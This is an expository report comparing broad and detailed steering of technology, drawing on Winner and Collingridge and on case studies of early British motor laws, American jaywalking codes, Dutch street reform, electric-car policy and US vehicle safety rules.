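# Steering Technology Broadly or in Detail: Evidence from Cars, Drugs, Genetic Engineering and the Internet

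## Two ways of steering a technology

Governments, courts, companies and professional bodies all try to steer technology, that is, to change what people build or how they use it. They can do this broadly or in detail. A government that thinks a certain car is too dangerous can steer broadly by banning its sale, or in detail by allowing the sale but requiring the maker to fit seat belts. The ban determines whether people can have the car at all, while the seat-belt rule changes one part of it.

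*Coarse steering* means acting on a technology's broad direction: whether anyone develops or adopts it, for what purpose, or which rival replaces it. *Fine-grained steering* means acting on the details of a technology that is going ahead: its design features, the tests it must pass, its safeguards, and the conditions for using it.

Limiting the purposes a technology may serve is coarse steering, though it can look like a mere condition of use. From 1953 the United States promoted the peaceful use of nuclear technology under the name Atoms for Peace, while governments negotiated treaties to keep more countries from building bombs (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, RAND). These efforts were coarse because they favoured one whole class of uses and aimed to shut off another, whereas requiring each reactor operator to hold a licence is fine-grained steering.

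The political theorist Langdon Winner made nearly the same distinction in his essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, first published in the journal *Daedalus* in 1980. He was writing about who gains and who loses authority when a community adopts a technology. He wrote that the most important decision is often a "yes or no" about whether to develop and adopt it, and his examples included pesticides, dams and nuclear reactors. Other choices follow a yes. A utility company with permission to build a power line still has to settle its route and the design of its towers, and people fight over those too.

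Winner used the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers worked on from the late 1940s, as an example of both. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 to about 600, while the harvest grew. These changes followed from adopting the machine. Its designers later added electronic sorters, and Winner argued that this design change altered the machine's effect on wealth and power in Californian farming.

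Winner's yes-or-no choice about whether to adopt a technology is narrower than coarse steering, which also includes choices about purpose and between rival products. He also made the stronger claim that, for some technologies, the decision to adopt them determines nearly all their political effects, because changing the design makes little difference. In his view, an atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command however it is built. He feared that if plutonium became a common reactor fuel, guarding it would lead to covert surveillance and emergency police powers.

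How much design can do depends on the harm in question. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, reviewed some forty years of risk control in *Social Control of Technological Risks* and judged the safety record of civilian reactors a remarkable success. He credited this largely to many layers of safeguards in equipment, procedures and training. Winner had already granted that society might manage some of the safety risks, but he was worried about the toll on freedom, which a good accident record does not address.

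### Where the line blurs

Suppose a regulator requires a safety test for every new pesticide. If the test costs $2 million and a typical pesticide earns its maker $50 million, makers will pay for the test and keep developing pesticides. This is fine-grained steering. If the test costs $60 million, no maker will bring a pesticide to market, so the test is effectively a ban. This is coarse steering, whatever the regulator intended, because the distinction depends on whether the technology goes ahead. A $10 million test does both, since it barely affects a pesticide for wheat but stops a minor-crop pesticide that would have earned $5 million.

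A subsidy for a rival product can be coarse steering even though it puts no rule on the product that the government wants to displace, because it affects which of the two wins. The economist Joshua Gans models this problem in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), with two competing technological paths and a regulator who is unsure what harm may come. Here too, how coarse the steering is depends on the size of the subsidy. A payment that moves a few buyers leaves the broad direction unchanged, but one that makes the rival cheaper for nearly everybody, year after year, changes it.

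A *moratorium*, an agreed or imposed halt that is meant to be temporary, can end in detailed rules. In the 1970s biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. According to Parson, the research then went ahead under tighter laboratory safety rules. This is best counted as two actions, a coarse one during the halt and a fine-grained one afterwards. Classifying the case only by its outcome would leave out the halt, which gave the experts time to write the rules.

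### Stages, entrenchment and the dilemma of control

Timing matters as much as grain. A technology's *stage* is how far its use has spread when somebody tries to steer it: before use, at first use, or in widespread use. Winner argued that people have by far the most latitude when they first introduce a technique, and that their choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit. *Entrenchment* is the state in which people have built so much around a technology that it is hard to change.

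Technologies become hard to change for several reasons. They come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Companies and users who gain from a product organise to defend it. Forecasts can also make a technology harder to change, as Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* with an example from energy. Planners fear a shortage, so they forecast high demand and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. Nobody finds out whether a smaller system would have been enough.

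The last example comes from David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain and published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. His *dilemma of control* is that a technology is easy to change before its effects are known and hard to change afterwards. Early on, there is too little evidence of harm to justify interfering. Once the harm is plain, Collingridge argued, changing course takes a lot of money and time. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his main illustration, the car. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to change, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the harms are plain and the car is very hard to change.

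Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, divide the argument into three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power. The one about knowledge looks weakest, because a new technology need not bring a new kind of harm. Engineers understood the effects of smoke and waste long before they met the particular machine that produces them. Parson finds that most of the big successes in environmental, health and safety control involved harms that were already understood in this way. Control usually lagged behind the spread of the product and then caught up, which is good enough only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime.

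Experts can also recognise a technology's dangers early and still lose the argument. The United States settled on leaded petrol in 1925. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts that around that time Yandell Henderson, professor of physiology at Yale, told a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease, and warned that the poisoning would come on gradually. By contrast, industry was already using chlorofluorocarbons on a large scale when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. The stage of a technology is therefore a guide to how much people have built around it, but a poor guide to what they know about it.

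Legal scholars at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) raise a different complaint. They do not deny that law often comes too early or too late, but they think people who consider only its timing overlook what law does while a technology is still being developed.

Collingridge thought his dilemma could be managed by making late changes cheap, rather than by forecasting better. In his view, people decide about new technologies under ignorance, meaning that they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them. He called a decision *corrigible* if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply.

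A region that needs more electricity can build one very large power station or several small ones. The large station takes years to build, and if demand fails to appear, the money is lost. Small stations cost more per unit of power, but the region can stop building them if demand falls short. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs Collingridge looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, prefabricated tower blocks and the American space shuttle. Genus and Stirling also draw from his work a caution about subsidies, since a state that spends heavily on one favoured technology may lose the alternatives it will want if that technology disappoints.

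Croy objects that all this costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution from cars, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. He adds that a less flexible course can be reasonable when the mistakes that turn up are trivial or the goal is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. He would have developers include some corrigible options among those they pursue, without requiring every technology to be corrigible. He also notes that most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its effects were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

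Croy is right about how much to pay, but the objection has less force when the choice is between two known designs. Their lead times and unit sizes are known before they are built, so one can tell which would be cheaper to abandon without forecasting harm. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge left vague who should do the correcting and how the people affected would get a say. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review about AI, gives part of an answer. It argues that correction depends on a way of recording evidence, access to someone with authority, a reasoned reply that others can review, and the practical power to carry out that reply. An advisory panel whose findings never reach the people who control the contracts fails that test, however good its reports are. Parson would make the rules themselves correctable, so that a regulator who must act on limited knowledge can later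 tighten or loosen them.

### Four questions to ask of a case

Whether an attempt at steering worked is really four questions.

1. Did the technology change, compared with what would have happened without the action?
2. Did the change last?
3. Did it reduce the harm that the action aimed at?
4. What did it cost?

The first question involves a comparison with the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the rule. A ban on a product that buyers were already abandoning changes very little, even if every shop obeys it. If technology followed a path that human choices barely alter, as technological determinists hold, the answer to the first question would nearly always be no. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a neighbouring country without the rule or the trend before the rule began.

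A change in technology can last while the harm it was meant to reduce partly returns. Cars that use less fuel are cheaper to drive, so people drive more. Parson cites an estimate that this undoes up to a third of the saving. A brief change in technology can also have a lasting effect. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines, at an estimated cost of $500,000, in his Chicago reaper factory, where he was fighting the iron moulders' union. The machines made worse castings at higher cost, and he gave them up after three years. By then, according to Winner, he had used them to break the union.

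Harm is hardest to judge when the feared event is rare and catastrophic. No catastrophe followed when the recombinant DNA experiments resumed. Parson tentatively credits good management, but he allows that the scientists may have taken a dangerous step and been lucky. A few decades without a catastrophe are consistent with either explanation.

Cost includes the money companies spend on complying, the benefits people go without, and any harm done by the *substitute*, meaning another way of getting much the same benefit. Giving up nuclear power, for instance, may mean burning more coal. Parson compares about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected cancer deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. Estimates for Chernobyl vary widely, but even an earlier one of 10,000 is below that single year's figure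 for American coal. A ban costs less when there is a good substitute.

### Why cars, medicines, genetic engineering and the internet

Rules for these four technologies came at very different stages. Millions of people were driving before governments did much about exhaust fumes. In many countries, drug makers must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. Biologists halted some genetic experiments before there was any product to regulate. The internet consists largely of software and shared standards, which cross borders easily. They pass through few *chokepoints*, such as factories, border checks or licensing, where officials can enforce rules.

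Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people were already drawing on those cases and because the cases differed from each other. Both reasons also apply to this report's use of genetic engineering and the internet. Cars and medicines add long records of governments trying both broad and detailed steering, so the two approaches can be compared within a single technology.

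The four technologies are a small, non-random sample, and most of the evidence comes from the United States and Europe. Successful early bans are probably undercounted, because historians are drawn to famous fights and a technology dropped early leaves no industry and few records. The cases are also not independent, since people who argued over cloning had the recombinant DNA halt in mind. Cases like these can disprove a claim that some kind of steering never works and show how it worked or failed, but they can't be used to estimate how often either kind succeeds.

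## Cars: their place in the street and the move to electric drive

The history of the car is less clear-cut than Collingridge's example, in which the car was easy to change in 1908 and very hard to change later. Britain restricted self-propelled vehicles decades before 1908 and then abandoned the restrictions. The Netherlands began taking street space back from cars in the 1970s, when millions of people were already driving, and the change has lasted for about fifty years.

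### Britain's red flag

The British Parliament passed the Locomotives Act of 1865 with steam engines in mind. These weighed up to 14 tons, and contractors drove them from farm to farm to pull ploughs. The Act limited them to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. An Act of 1878 cut the distance to 20 yards and dropped the flag, but some local authorities still demanded one. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) reports that Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz, enraged the police by sending his young son out with an inch of red ribbon on a pencil as his flag.

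By the 1890s there were light petrol and electric vehicles too, and the courts held that the same rules covered them. In April 1896 Lord Harris introduced a bill to change this. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, he gave the example of a motor tricycle, which could legally go out only with three attendants, one of them walking in front. Detailed rules written for one machine had nearly banned another, although Parliament had never debated whether to keep cars off the road.

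In the Commons that June, the minister, Henry Chaplin, argued that England had fallen far behind France and that foreigners held the main patents. Most objections in Hansard concern money and horses. Members feared that heavy vehicles would break up country roads, which local ratepayers had to repair, and one Irish member feared that horse breeding would suffer. A. J. Mundella, who supported the bill, wanted Parliament to leave speeds and wheel widths out of the statute so that officials could adjust them as the machines improved.

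The UK's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* freed vehicles under three tons from the old rules and capped their speed at 14 miles an hour. Lord Harris had warned that the two-ton limit in the first draft would exclude electric omnibuses, and the final Act did not count battery weight towards the limit. The 1865 Act stayed in force for heavy engines until 1930.

Karl Benz patented his motor car in 1886, so there were no cars for the law to restrict during the first two-thirds of the thirty-one years before the reform. In the last ten years, the law probably slowed the British motor industry, though nobody can separate its effect from the head start of French and German engineers. It did not affect the development of the car, which took place abroad. Once neighbouring countries had cars on the road, their example became an argument for repealing the restriction.

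### Cincinnati and the invention of jaywalking

Cars came to American cities later and in far greater numbers. The historian Peter Norton (2007), in *Street Rivals*, estimates that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three in four of those who died in cities were pedestrians. People had always walked in the street, and children played there. Most judges took their side, and cities set speed limits that hardly anyone obeyed. From 1917, Cincinnati's limit was 8 miles an hour in the business district and 15 in residential areas.

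In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the city's population, signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. The car trade organised against it, with the support of the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* reports that one manufacturer provided the entire $1,392.66 for the campaign in favour, while 2,200 donors gave $7,365.50 to the campaign against. The opponents warned that the law would build a wall around the city, since visitors' cars would need governors too, and pointed out that a driver could still coast downhill at any speed. The law lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012, so at least two-thirds of the people who had signed did not vote for it.

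A rule requiring governors would have changed what cars were for, because speed was what made a car worth buying and the rule would have built a 25-mile-an-hour limit into every engine. It looks like fine-grained steering only because a governor is a design feature. The industry understood what was at stake, and according to Norton, the Cincinnati vote did more than any other event to convince the carmakers, dealers and motoring clubs that called themselves "motordom" that they had to change people's idea of what a street was.

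The main tool of car interests was the word "jaywalker". A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Safety campaigns had Boy Scouts hand cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and in New York a clown played a jaywalker while a slow Model T bumped him from behind. The carmakers' trade association also offered newspapers a free accident service. Reporters filled in its forms, and the association sent back statistics with its own view of who was to blame. Norton found 119 articles in five large newspapers that used some form of "jaywalker" in all the years up to 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone.

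Los Angeles turned the idea into law. A traffic commission led by a regional salesman for the carmaker Studebaker hired a young researcher, Miller McClintock, to draft a code that confined pedestrians to crosswalks downtown. The code took effect in January 1925. Earlier rules of this kind had failed because pedestrians ignored them, so the local automobile club publicized the code for weeks before enforcement began, including through nightly radio talks. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders and let the crowd laugh at them. They made arrests later, and other cities copied the code.

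The industry's campaign was also coarse steering, and it succeeded. In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, Norton goes further and denies that cars came to dominate the street because a democratic majority chose it. The Cincinnati vote is some evidence against this, since 87% of voters rejected the governors. But one side outspent the other by five to one, and the vote was about a clumsy device rather than who owns the street. Still, the result suggests that by 1923 many people who did not sell cars already wanted them. Norton's evidence is also better at showing how the rules changed than at showing that they would have stayed the same without the campaign. Traffic deaths in Cincinnati rose from 103 in 1923 to 201 in 1934.

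### Dutch streets after 1971

Half a century later, the Dutch reopened the question of cars' place in the street. Between 1960 and 1970, the number of cars in the Netherlands quadrupled and cycling fell steeply, according to 99% Invisible's *De Fiets is Niets*. Road deaths reached 3,264 in 1972, according to DutchNews.nl (2023). Estimates of child road deaths in 1971 range from 450, in ETA's *Why don't road deaths make us angry?*, to 500, in Streetsblog's *The Origins of Holland's "Stop Murdering Children" Street Safety Movement* (2013).

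One of them was six-year-old Simone Langenhoff, whom a speeding driver killed in October 1971 as she cycled to school. Her father Vic, a journalist on the national newspaper *De Tijd*, wrote an article headlined "Stop de Kindermoord" ("Stop the Child Murder"), in which he asked for school buses to keep children away from traffic. The protest movement that took its name from his headline wanted to restrict cars instead, and its members blocked streets so that children could play in them.

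Arab producers cut off oil supplies to the Netherlands in October 1973, and the government banned Sunday driving for some weeks that winter, which let people see their towns without cars. From the mid-1970s the government paid for demonstration cycle routes in The Hague and Tilburg. In 1976 it gave legal status to the *woonerf*, a residential street where cars must keep to walking pace and children may play. Towns later closed whole districts to through traffic.

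Road deaths in the Netherlands fell from 1,166 in 2000 to 570 in 2013, the lowest total in the table, based on adding up the yearly figures in Statistics Netherlands' *More road traffic deaths in 2025*. Children benefited most, with deaths under the age of 15 falling from 65 a year in the late 1990s to 19 in 2018, according to *How many children are killed or get seriously injured in Dutch traffic?* by SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute.

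The cycle routes cannot explain the whole fall in Dutch road deaths, which began in 1973, before the demonstration routes existed. The Netherlands also introduced a legal limit on drivers' blood alcohol and lower speed limits in 1974, and made seat belts and moped helmets compulsory in 1975. Britain built few cycle routes, yet its road deaths fell by about 80% between 1966, when they reached a peacetime peak of nearly 8,000, and 2024. Dutch road deaths fell by 79% between 1972 and 2024.

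The Dutch got the same fall in deaths as Britain while a large part of the population went on cycling unprotected. Many Britons stopped, and bicycles now account for only about 2% of trips in England, against more than a quarter in the Netherlands. Schepers, Twisk and colleagues report in *The Dutch road to a high level of cycling safety* that the number of cyclists killed per billion kilometres cycled fell by 80% over thirty years. They credit the traffic-calmed districts and also the motorways, which draw fast cars away from the streets where people cycle. According to road.cc, the study found that traffic education contributed little or nothing and that the strict liability law had no major effect. So the clearest result of the street reform is that it kept people cycling and made cycling much safer, though it probably accounts for only a modest share of the total fall in deaths.

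Dutch road deaths stopped declining around 2010, according to SWOV's director, Martin Damen, in eDriving's *New data reveals 675 killed in road crashes in the Netherlands*. He credits most of the fall between 2000 and then to the Sustainable Road Safety programme. In 2025 the toll rose to 759, including 281 cyclists, which is more cyclists than died in 2000. The rise in cyclist deaths that year was entirely among men aged 70 and over, and at least 41% of the cyclists who died were on electric bicycles.

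The Dutch change lasted despite coming so late because mass car ownership was only about a decade old, and most people still had a bicycle, short journeys and flat ground, so they could cycle instead of driving. Towns could also make the change in small steps. They could slow traffic on one street, see what happened, and undo the work cheaply if it went wrong, as Collingridge recommended. An American suburb built in the 1950s with no shop within walking distance had neither a ready substitute for the car nor a way to change in small steps.

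### Why the first electric cars lost

Electric drive predates the dominance of petrol cars. In 1900 American factories made 4,192 cars, of which 1,575 were electric, 936 ran on petrol and the rest ran on steam. Electric cars were quiet and clean and started without a hand crank, but by the 1920s they had almost vanished from the market.

Some historians attribute the electric car's early failure more to taste and business than to engineering. David Kirsch, in *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History* (2000), argues that technical inferiority alone cannot explain it. Gijs Mom, in *The Electric Vehicle* (2004), stresses that early buyers wanted a car for adventure, one they could race, tour in and even repair by the roadside, and the electric car was too predictable for them. Makers also advertised it to women, which made it less appealing to men.

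The batteries were very poor, however. A kilogram of petrol holds about 12,000 watt-hours of energy. If an engine of the time turned 15% of that into motion, it delivered 1,800 watt-hours. A kilogram of lead-acid battery held perhaps 25 watt-hours, and a motor that used 80% of it delivered 20. Petrol therefore supplied about ninety times as much useful energy for its weight. A driver could also refill a petrol tank in minutes, whereas typical electric cars went 30 to 50 miles and then needed hours of charging.

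Price, ease of starting and electricity supply mattered too. In 1912 an electric roadster cost about $1,750 and a petrol car about $650. That year Cadillac fitted its petrol cars with an electric starter, so drivers no longer needed a hand crank. Few homes outside the cities had electricity. Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen, economic historians at Lund University, estimated in 2021 that if the grid had spread fifteen or twenty years earlier, electric cars might have prevailed over petrol cars, especially in big cities.

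The two explanations partly overlap, because a short range matters only to people who want to drive far, and the taste for touring was cultural. The battery was good enough for firms that delivered goods around a town, and they kept using electric lorries for years after private electric cars had faded. Taste cannot explain why electric cars failed a second time, when cranks were long gone, nearly every garage had a socket and a government was demanding the cars.

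### Quotas, tax breaks and industrial policy

That second failure happened in California. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, told the seven largest carmakers that 2% of the cars they sold there in 1998 must emit nothing from the tailpipe, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. This was a *technology-forcing standard*, a rule that requires performance no product on sale yet achieves. It was also coarse steering, because it was meant to bring in a rival to the petrol engine, whereas exhaust limits had only required cleaner petrol engines.

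General Motors began leasing an electric car, the EV1, in 1996. The first version still used lead-acid batteries and went less than 100 miles on a charge. In March 1996, after expert advisers said better batteries would not be ready by 1998, the California Air Resources Board dropped its zero-emission car quotas for the years before 2003. Carmakers sued over the remaining quotas, and later revisions let them meet much of the requirement with hybrids and other low-emission petrol cars. General Motors took back its roughly 1,100 EV1s and crushed most of them.

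No company in any country, including those California did not regulate, sold a long-range electric car at an ordinary price in the 1990s. Battery technology explains this better than a conspiracy among carmakers, though they did lobby hard and critics of the industry blame them. Lithium-ion cells went on sale in 1991, in consumer electronics, and the price of a car battery pack fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024.

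The weakened quota still did some good. Other states adopted it, and when Tesla started selling electric cars, it earned hundreds of millions of dollars by selling surplus credits to rivals that had missed the quota. The 1990 rule came too early, but because it was still in place, regulators could tighten it when batteries improved.

Norway's tax breaks for electric cars also had little effect until there were good cars to buy. Norway exempted electric cars from purchase tax in 1990 and from its 25% value-added tax in 2001, while taxing petrol cars heavily, but in 2010 electric cars were still under 1% of sales. Then carmakers started to offer models that people wanted, and the tax gap made them cheaper than petrol cars. In 2025 about 96% of new cars in Norway were fully electric, compared with just over a third in Sweden, where buyers could choose the same models without so large a tax advantage.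 That difference is about as good an estimate of a policy's effect as a single pair of countries can give, though Norway also has cheap hydroelectric power and no large car industry to defend petrol. The tax breaks cost the state tens of billions of kroner a year. In 2023 it began to charge value-added tax on the part of an electric car's price above 500,000 kroner, and at the start of 2026 it lowered that threshold to 300,000.

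China wanted to build a car industry as well as clean its air. Its carmakers were decades behind foreign rivals on petrol engines but could start level with them on electric drive. From 2009 the central government subsidised buyers, and later it waived the purchase tax and copied California's credit system. Large cities that rationed number plates for petrol cars issued them freely for electric ones. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, put the state's support between 2009 and 2023 at about $231 billion. In 2025 battery cars and plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine, made up about half of China's new vehicle sales. Some of the money went to firms that failed, but it also built a battery industry that has made electric cars cheaper everywhere.

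The United States has gone the other way. In 2022 California adopted a rule that all new cars sold there in 2035 must be zero-emission vehicles or plug-in hybrids. In 2025 Congress revoked the federal permission the state needed to enforce it, and California and ten other states sued. Congress also ended the $7,500 federal tax credit for buyers of electric cars, effective from 30 September that year. The electric share of new car sales fell from over 10% in the third quarter to under 6% in the fourth. Some buyers had hurried to beat the deadline, so the drop overstates the lasting effect. For 2025 as a whole the share was about 8%.

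Battery cars took about 17% of the European Union's market in 2025. The dispute there is over a 2023 law that requires carmakers to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars by 100% from 2021 levels by 2035, which in effect ends sales of ordinary petrol and diesel cars. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a 90% cut instead, with carmakers offsetting the rest. Padeanu's *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035* describes a deal in October 2026 between the three main centrist groups in the European Parliament to lower the cut to 87.5%. At that level, one new car in eight could still emit as much as the average new car of 2021, or one in four could emit half as much.

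The Parliament's environment committee adopted that figure in November by 48 votes to 30 (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*, 2026). Its draft also allows carmakers to use credits for low-carbon European steel, which are meant to bring the total to 95%. Meanwhile, Germany offered to back France's demand for rules favouring European products in return for French support for a weaker target, according to press reports summarised in Amelang's *France and Germany strike deal to further weaken EU combustion engine phaseout* (2026). Under the latest plans, carmakers would no longer have to offset the remaining 10% (Euronews, *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push*, 7 December 2026). The 100% target remains law until the Parliament and the member states agree on a replacement.

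## Cars: crash safety and exhaust standards

California's sales quota and Europe's 2035 target aim to replace the petrol car, but most car regulation only changes its parts. In the United States, this detailed regulation began in earnest in the 1960s, when Americans already owned more than 70 million cars and about 47,000 people a year died on the roads.

### The 1966 act and its standards

For decades the industry and most safety campaigns had blamed crashes on bad driving. In 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that car design caused much of the harm. He relied on researchers who divided a crash into two collisions. First the car hits something, and a fraction of a second later the people inside hit part of the car, such as a rigid steering column or a hard metal dashboard. Engineers can make the second collision survivable even though drivers will always make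 mistakes.

Nader's claims about particular models were weaker. The book's best-known chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair as prone to losing control in turns, but a 1972 government study found that it handled no worse than similar cars. The finding hardly mattered by then, because the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act had been law since 1966. General Motors had made Nader famous by hiring private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologised at a Senate hearing in March of that year. Both houses passed the Act without a vote against, and President Lyndon Johnson signed it in September.

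The act required the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) soon took over the job. The first standards took effect in January 1968. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the early requirements included seat belts, a dual braking system, a padded instrument panel and an energy-absorbing steering column.

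Most standards set a test result and leave the design to the maker. To test steering, a laboratory drives a block shaped like a human torso into the steering wheel at 15 miles an hour. The force on the block must stay below 2,500 pounds, apart from very brief peaks. A maker can pass with a column that telescopes, one that crumples, or any other design that meets the limit.

Carmakers certify that their own cars meet every safety standard, and no official approves the cars before they go on sale. NHTSA buys some from dealers to check. If a car fails, or turns out to have a dangerous defect, the maker must recall it. Makers could charge for the repair until the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* required them to do it free. This system gets new models to buyers quickly, but some faults are discovered only when thousands of people are driving the cars.

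### Counting the lives saved

The fullest estimate, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* by the NHTSA statistician Kahane (2015), is that such technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012.

NHTSA had already measured each safety device separately, by comparing deaths in cars built just before and just after a model received it. Kahane took the official records of fatal crashes and calculated how many more people would have died without the devices, removing the newest first. Suppose 381 drivers died in head-on crashes with another vehicle, all wearing belts in cars with air bags. Air bags cut the risk of death for such drivers by 25.3%, so without them 510 would have died. Belts cut the risk by 42%, so without belts either, 879 would have died. The energy-absorbing steering column cut it by 12.1%, so without any of the three devices, 1,000 would have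 died. Together the devices saved 619 people.

Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, or 54%, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Steering columns come next with 79,989. The order in which Kahane removes the devices affects these shares but not the total. For 2012 alone, this method gives 15,485 lives saved by belts, whereas NHTSA's official figure, which counts only the additional people who would have died if nobody had buckled up, is 12,174.

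The risk of dying per mile travelled in a car or light truck fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane attributes a 56% cut to the vehicles and the belts people wore in them, and a cut of about the same size to everything else, including motorways, drunk-driving laws, better emergency medicine and an older population of drivers. (The two multiply: 44% of 43% is 19%.)

The estimate of 613,501 lives saved overstates the effect of the rules. It includes lives saved by devices that makers fitted before any rule required them, and by some that no rule ever required. Its baseline is a world in which cars stayed as safe as they were in 1955 and nobody wore a belt, but some makers would have improved safety even without a safety act. The biggest jump in lives saved each year also came from laws aimed at drivers. The number rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, as the states began to fine people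 for not wearing belts that had been in their cars for years.

### Whether safer cars made drivers careless

Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist who had already published a critique of American drug regulation, claimed in 1975 that the safety rules had not reduced road deaths. He used earlier trends to project how many people would have died without the rules, and the actual number was no lower. In a 2016 Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt*, he argues that people who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to drive carefully, so the rules caused more accidents. The additional victims included people outside the car, such as pedestrians.

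If Peltzman was right, Kahane's total is too high, because Kahane's method assumes that belts don't change the number of dangerous crashes. Suppose 1,000 drivers a year die without belts, and belts halve the risk of death in a crash but lead drivers to have a fifth more dangerous crashes. Then 1,200 crashes occur that would have killed an unbelted driver, and 600 drivers die. Kahane's method gives 600 lives saved when the real gain is 400, and it leaves out any pedestrians killed in the extra crashes.

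Most later work rejects the claim that drivers cancelled the whole gain. Garbacz re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham found some in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984), but the engineering gains were much larger. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied the state belt laws in 2003 and found that wearing belts reduced deaths by less than NHTSA assumed, but they found no sign that it made people drive more carelessly.

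Peltzman's figures also stopped too early, in 1972. Kahane estimates that the new devices prevented only about 5% of potential deaths that year, because most cars on the road were older than the rules. An effect that small is hard to detect in national death totals, which also vary with the economy and the number of teenage drivers.

Some safety devices may still change how people drive. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) point out that most earlier studies had found that riskier driving offset some of the safety gains, but those studies used national or state totals, which mix careful and careless drivers. They followed individual drivers and found that air bags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that people used the added safety to travel faster. That seems more plausible for antilock brakes, which a driver can feel working, than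 for a collapsible steering column, which few drivers know they have.

### The car that would not start

Seat belts protect only the people who wear them, and in the early 1970s most Americans did not. NHTSA first tried a buzzer, which owners silenced by knotting the belt or fastening it behind the seat. From 15 August 1973 it required cars without automatic protection, such as air bags, to have an ignition interlock. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), the engine would start only if the driver sat down first and then pulled the belt out more than four inches or latched it.

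A bag of groceries on the front passenger seat could also trigger the interlock. By March 1974 somebody was selling a device to defeat it, and a member of Congress asked NHTSA about the offer for a constituent (Schneider 1974, *FMVSS Interpretation*). Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who co-wrote a history of the agency, says Congress received more letters complaining about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", in which President Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor dismissed.

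Congress banned the requirement in October 1974, fourteen months after it took effect. It also limited belt buzzers to eight seconds and barred NHTSA from allowing makers to use an interlock to meet a standard (U.S. Code 2009). In 2012 Congress let makers choose to fit one, but NHTSA still cannot require it.

The interlock was a smaller engineering change than a new steering column, but it interfered with every driver on every trip. The state belt laws of the 1980s also required drivers to wear belts, but they lasted. Under a belt law, a driver can still start the car unbelted and risk a fine, which many people evidently minded less. In 1984 the Transportation Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, also put pressure on the states by ruling that carmakers would have to fit air bags or automatic belts unless states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws. The carmakers promptly began to lobby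 for the laws. Congress eventually required air bags anyway, in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

### Forcing a cleaner exhaust

A buyer who pays for a stronger door benefits from it, but the benefit of a cleaner exhaust goes almost entirely to other people. Phil Myers, the president of the car engineers' professional society, made this point in 1970 in support of new rules. Johnson recounts in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that Myers thought buyers would not choose to pay for cleaner cars, so government had to shape the market.

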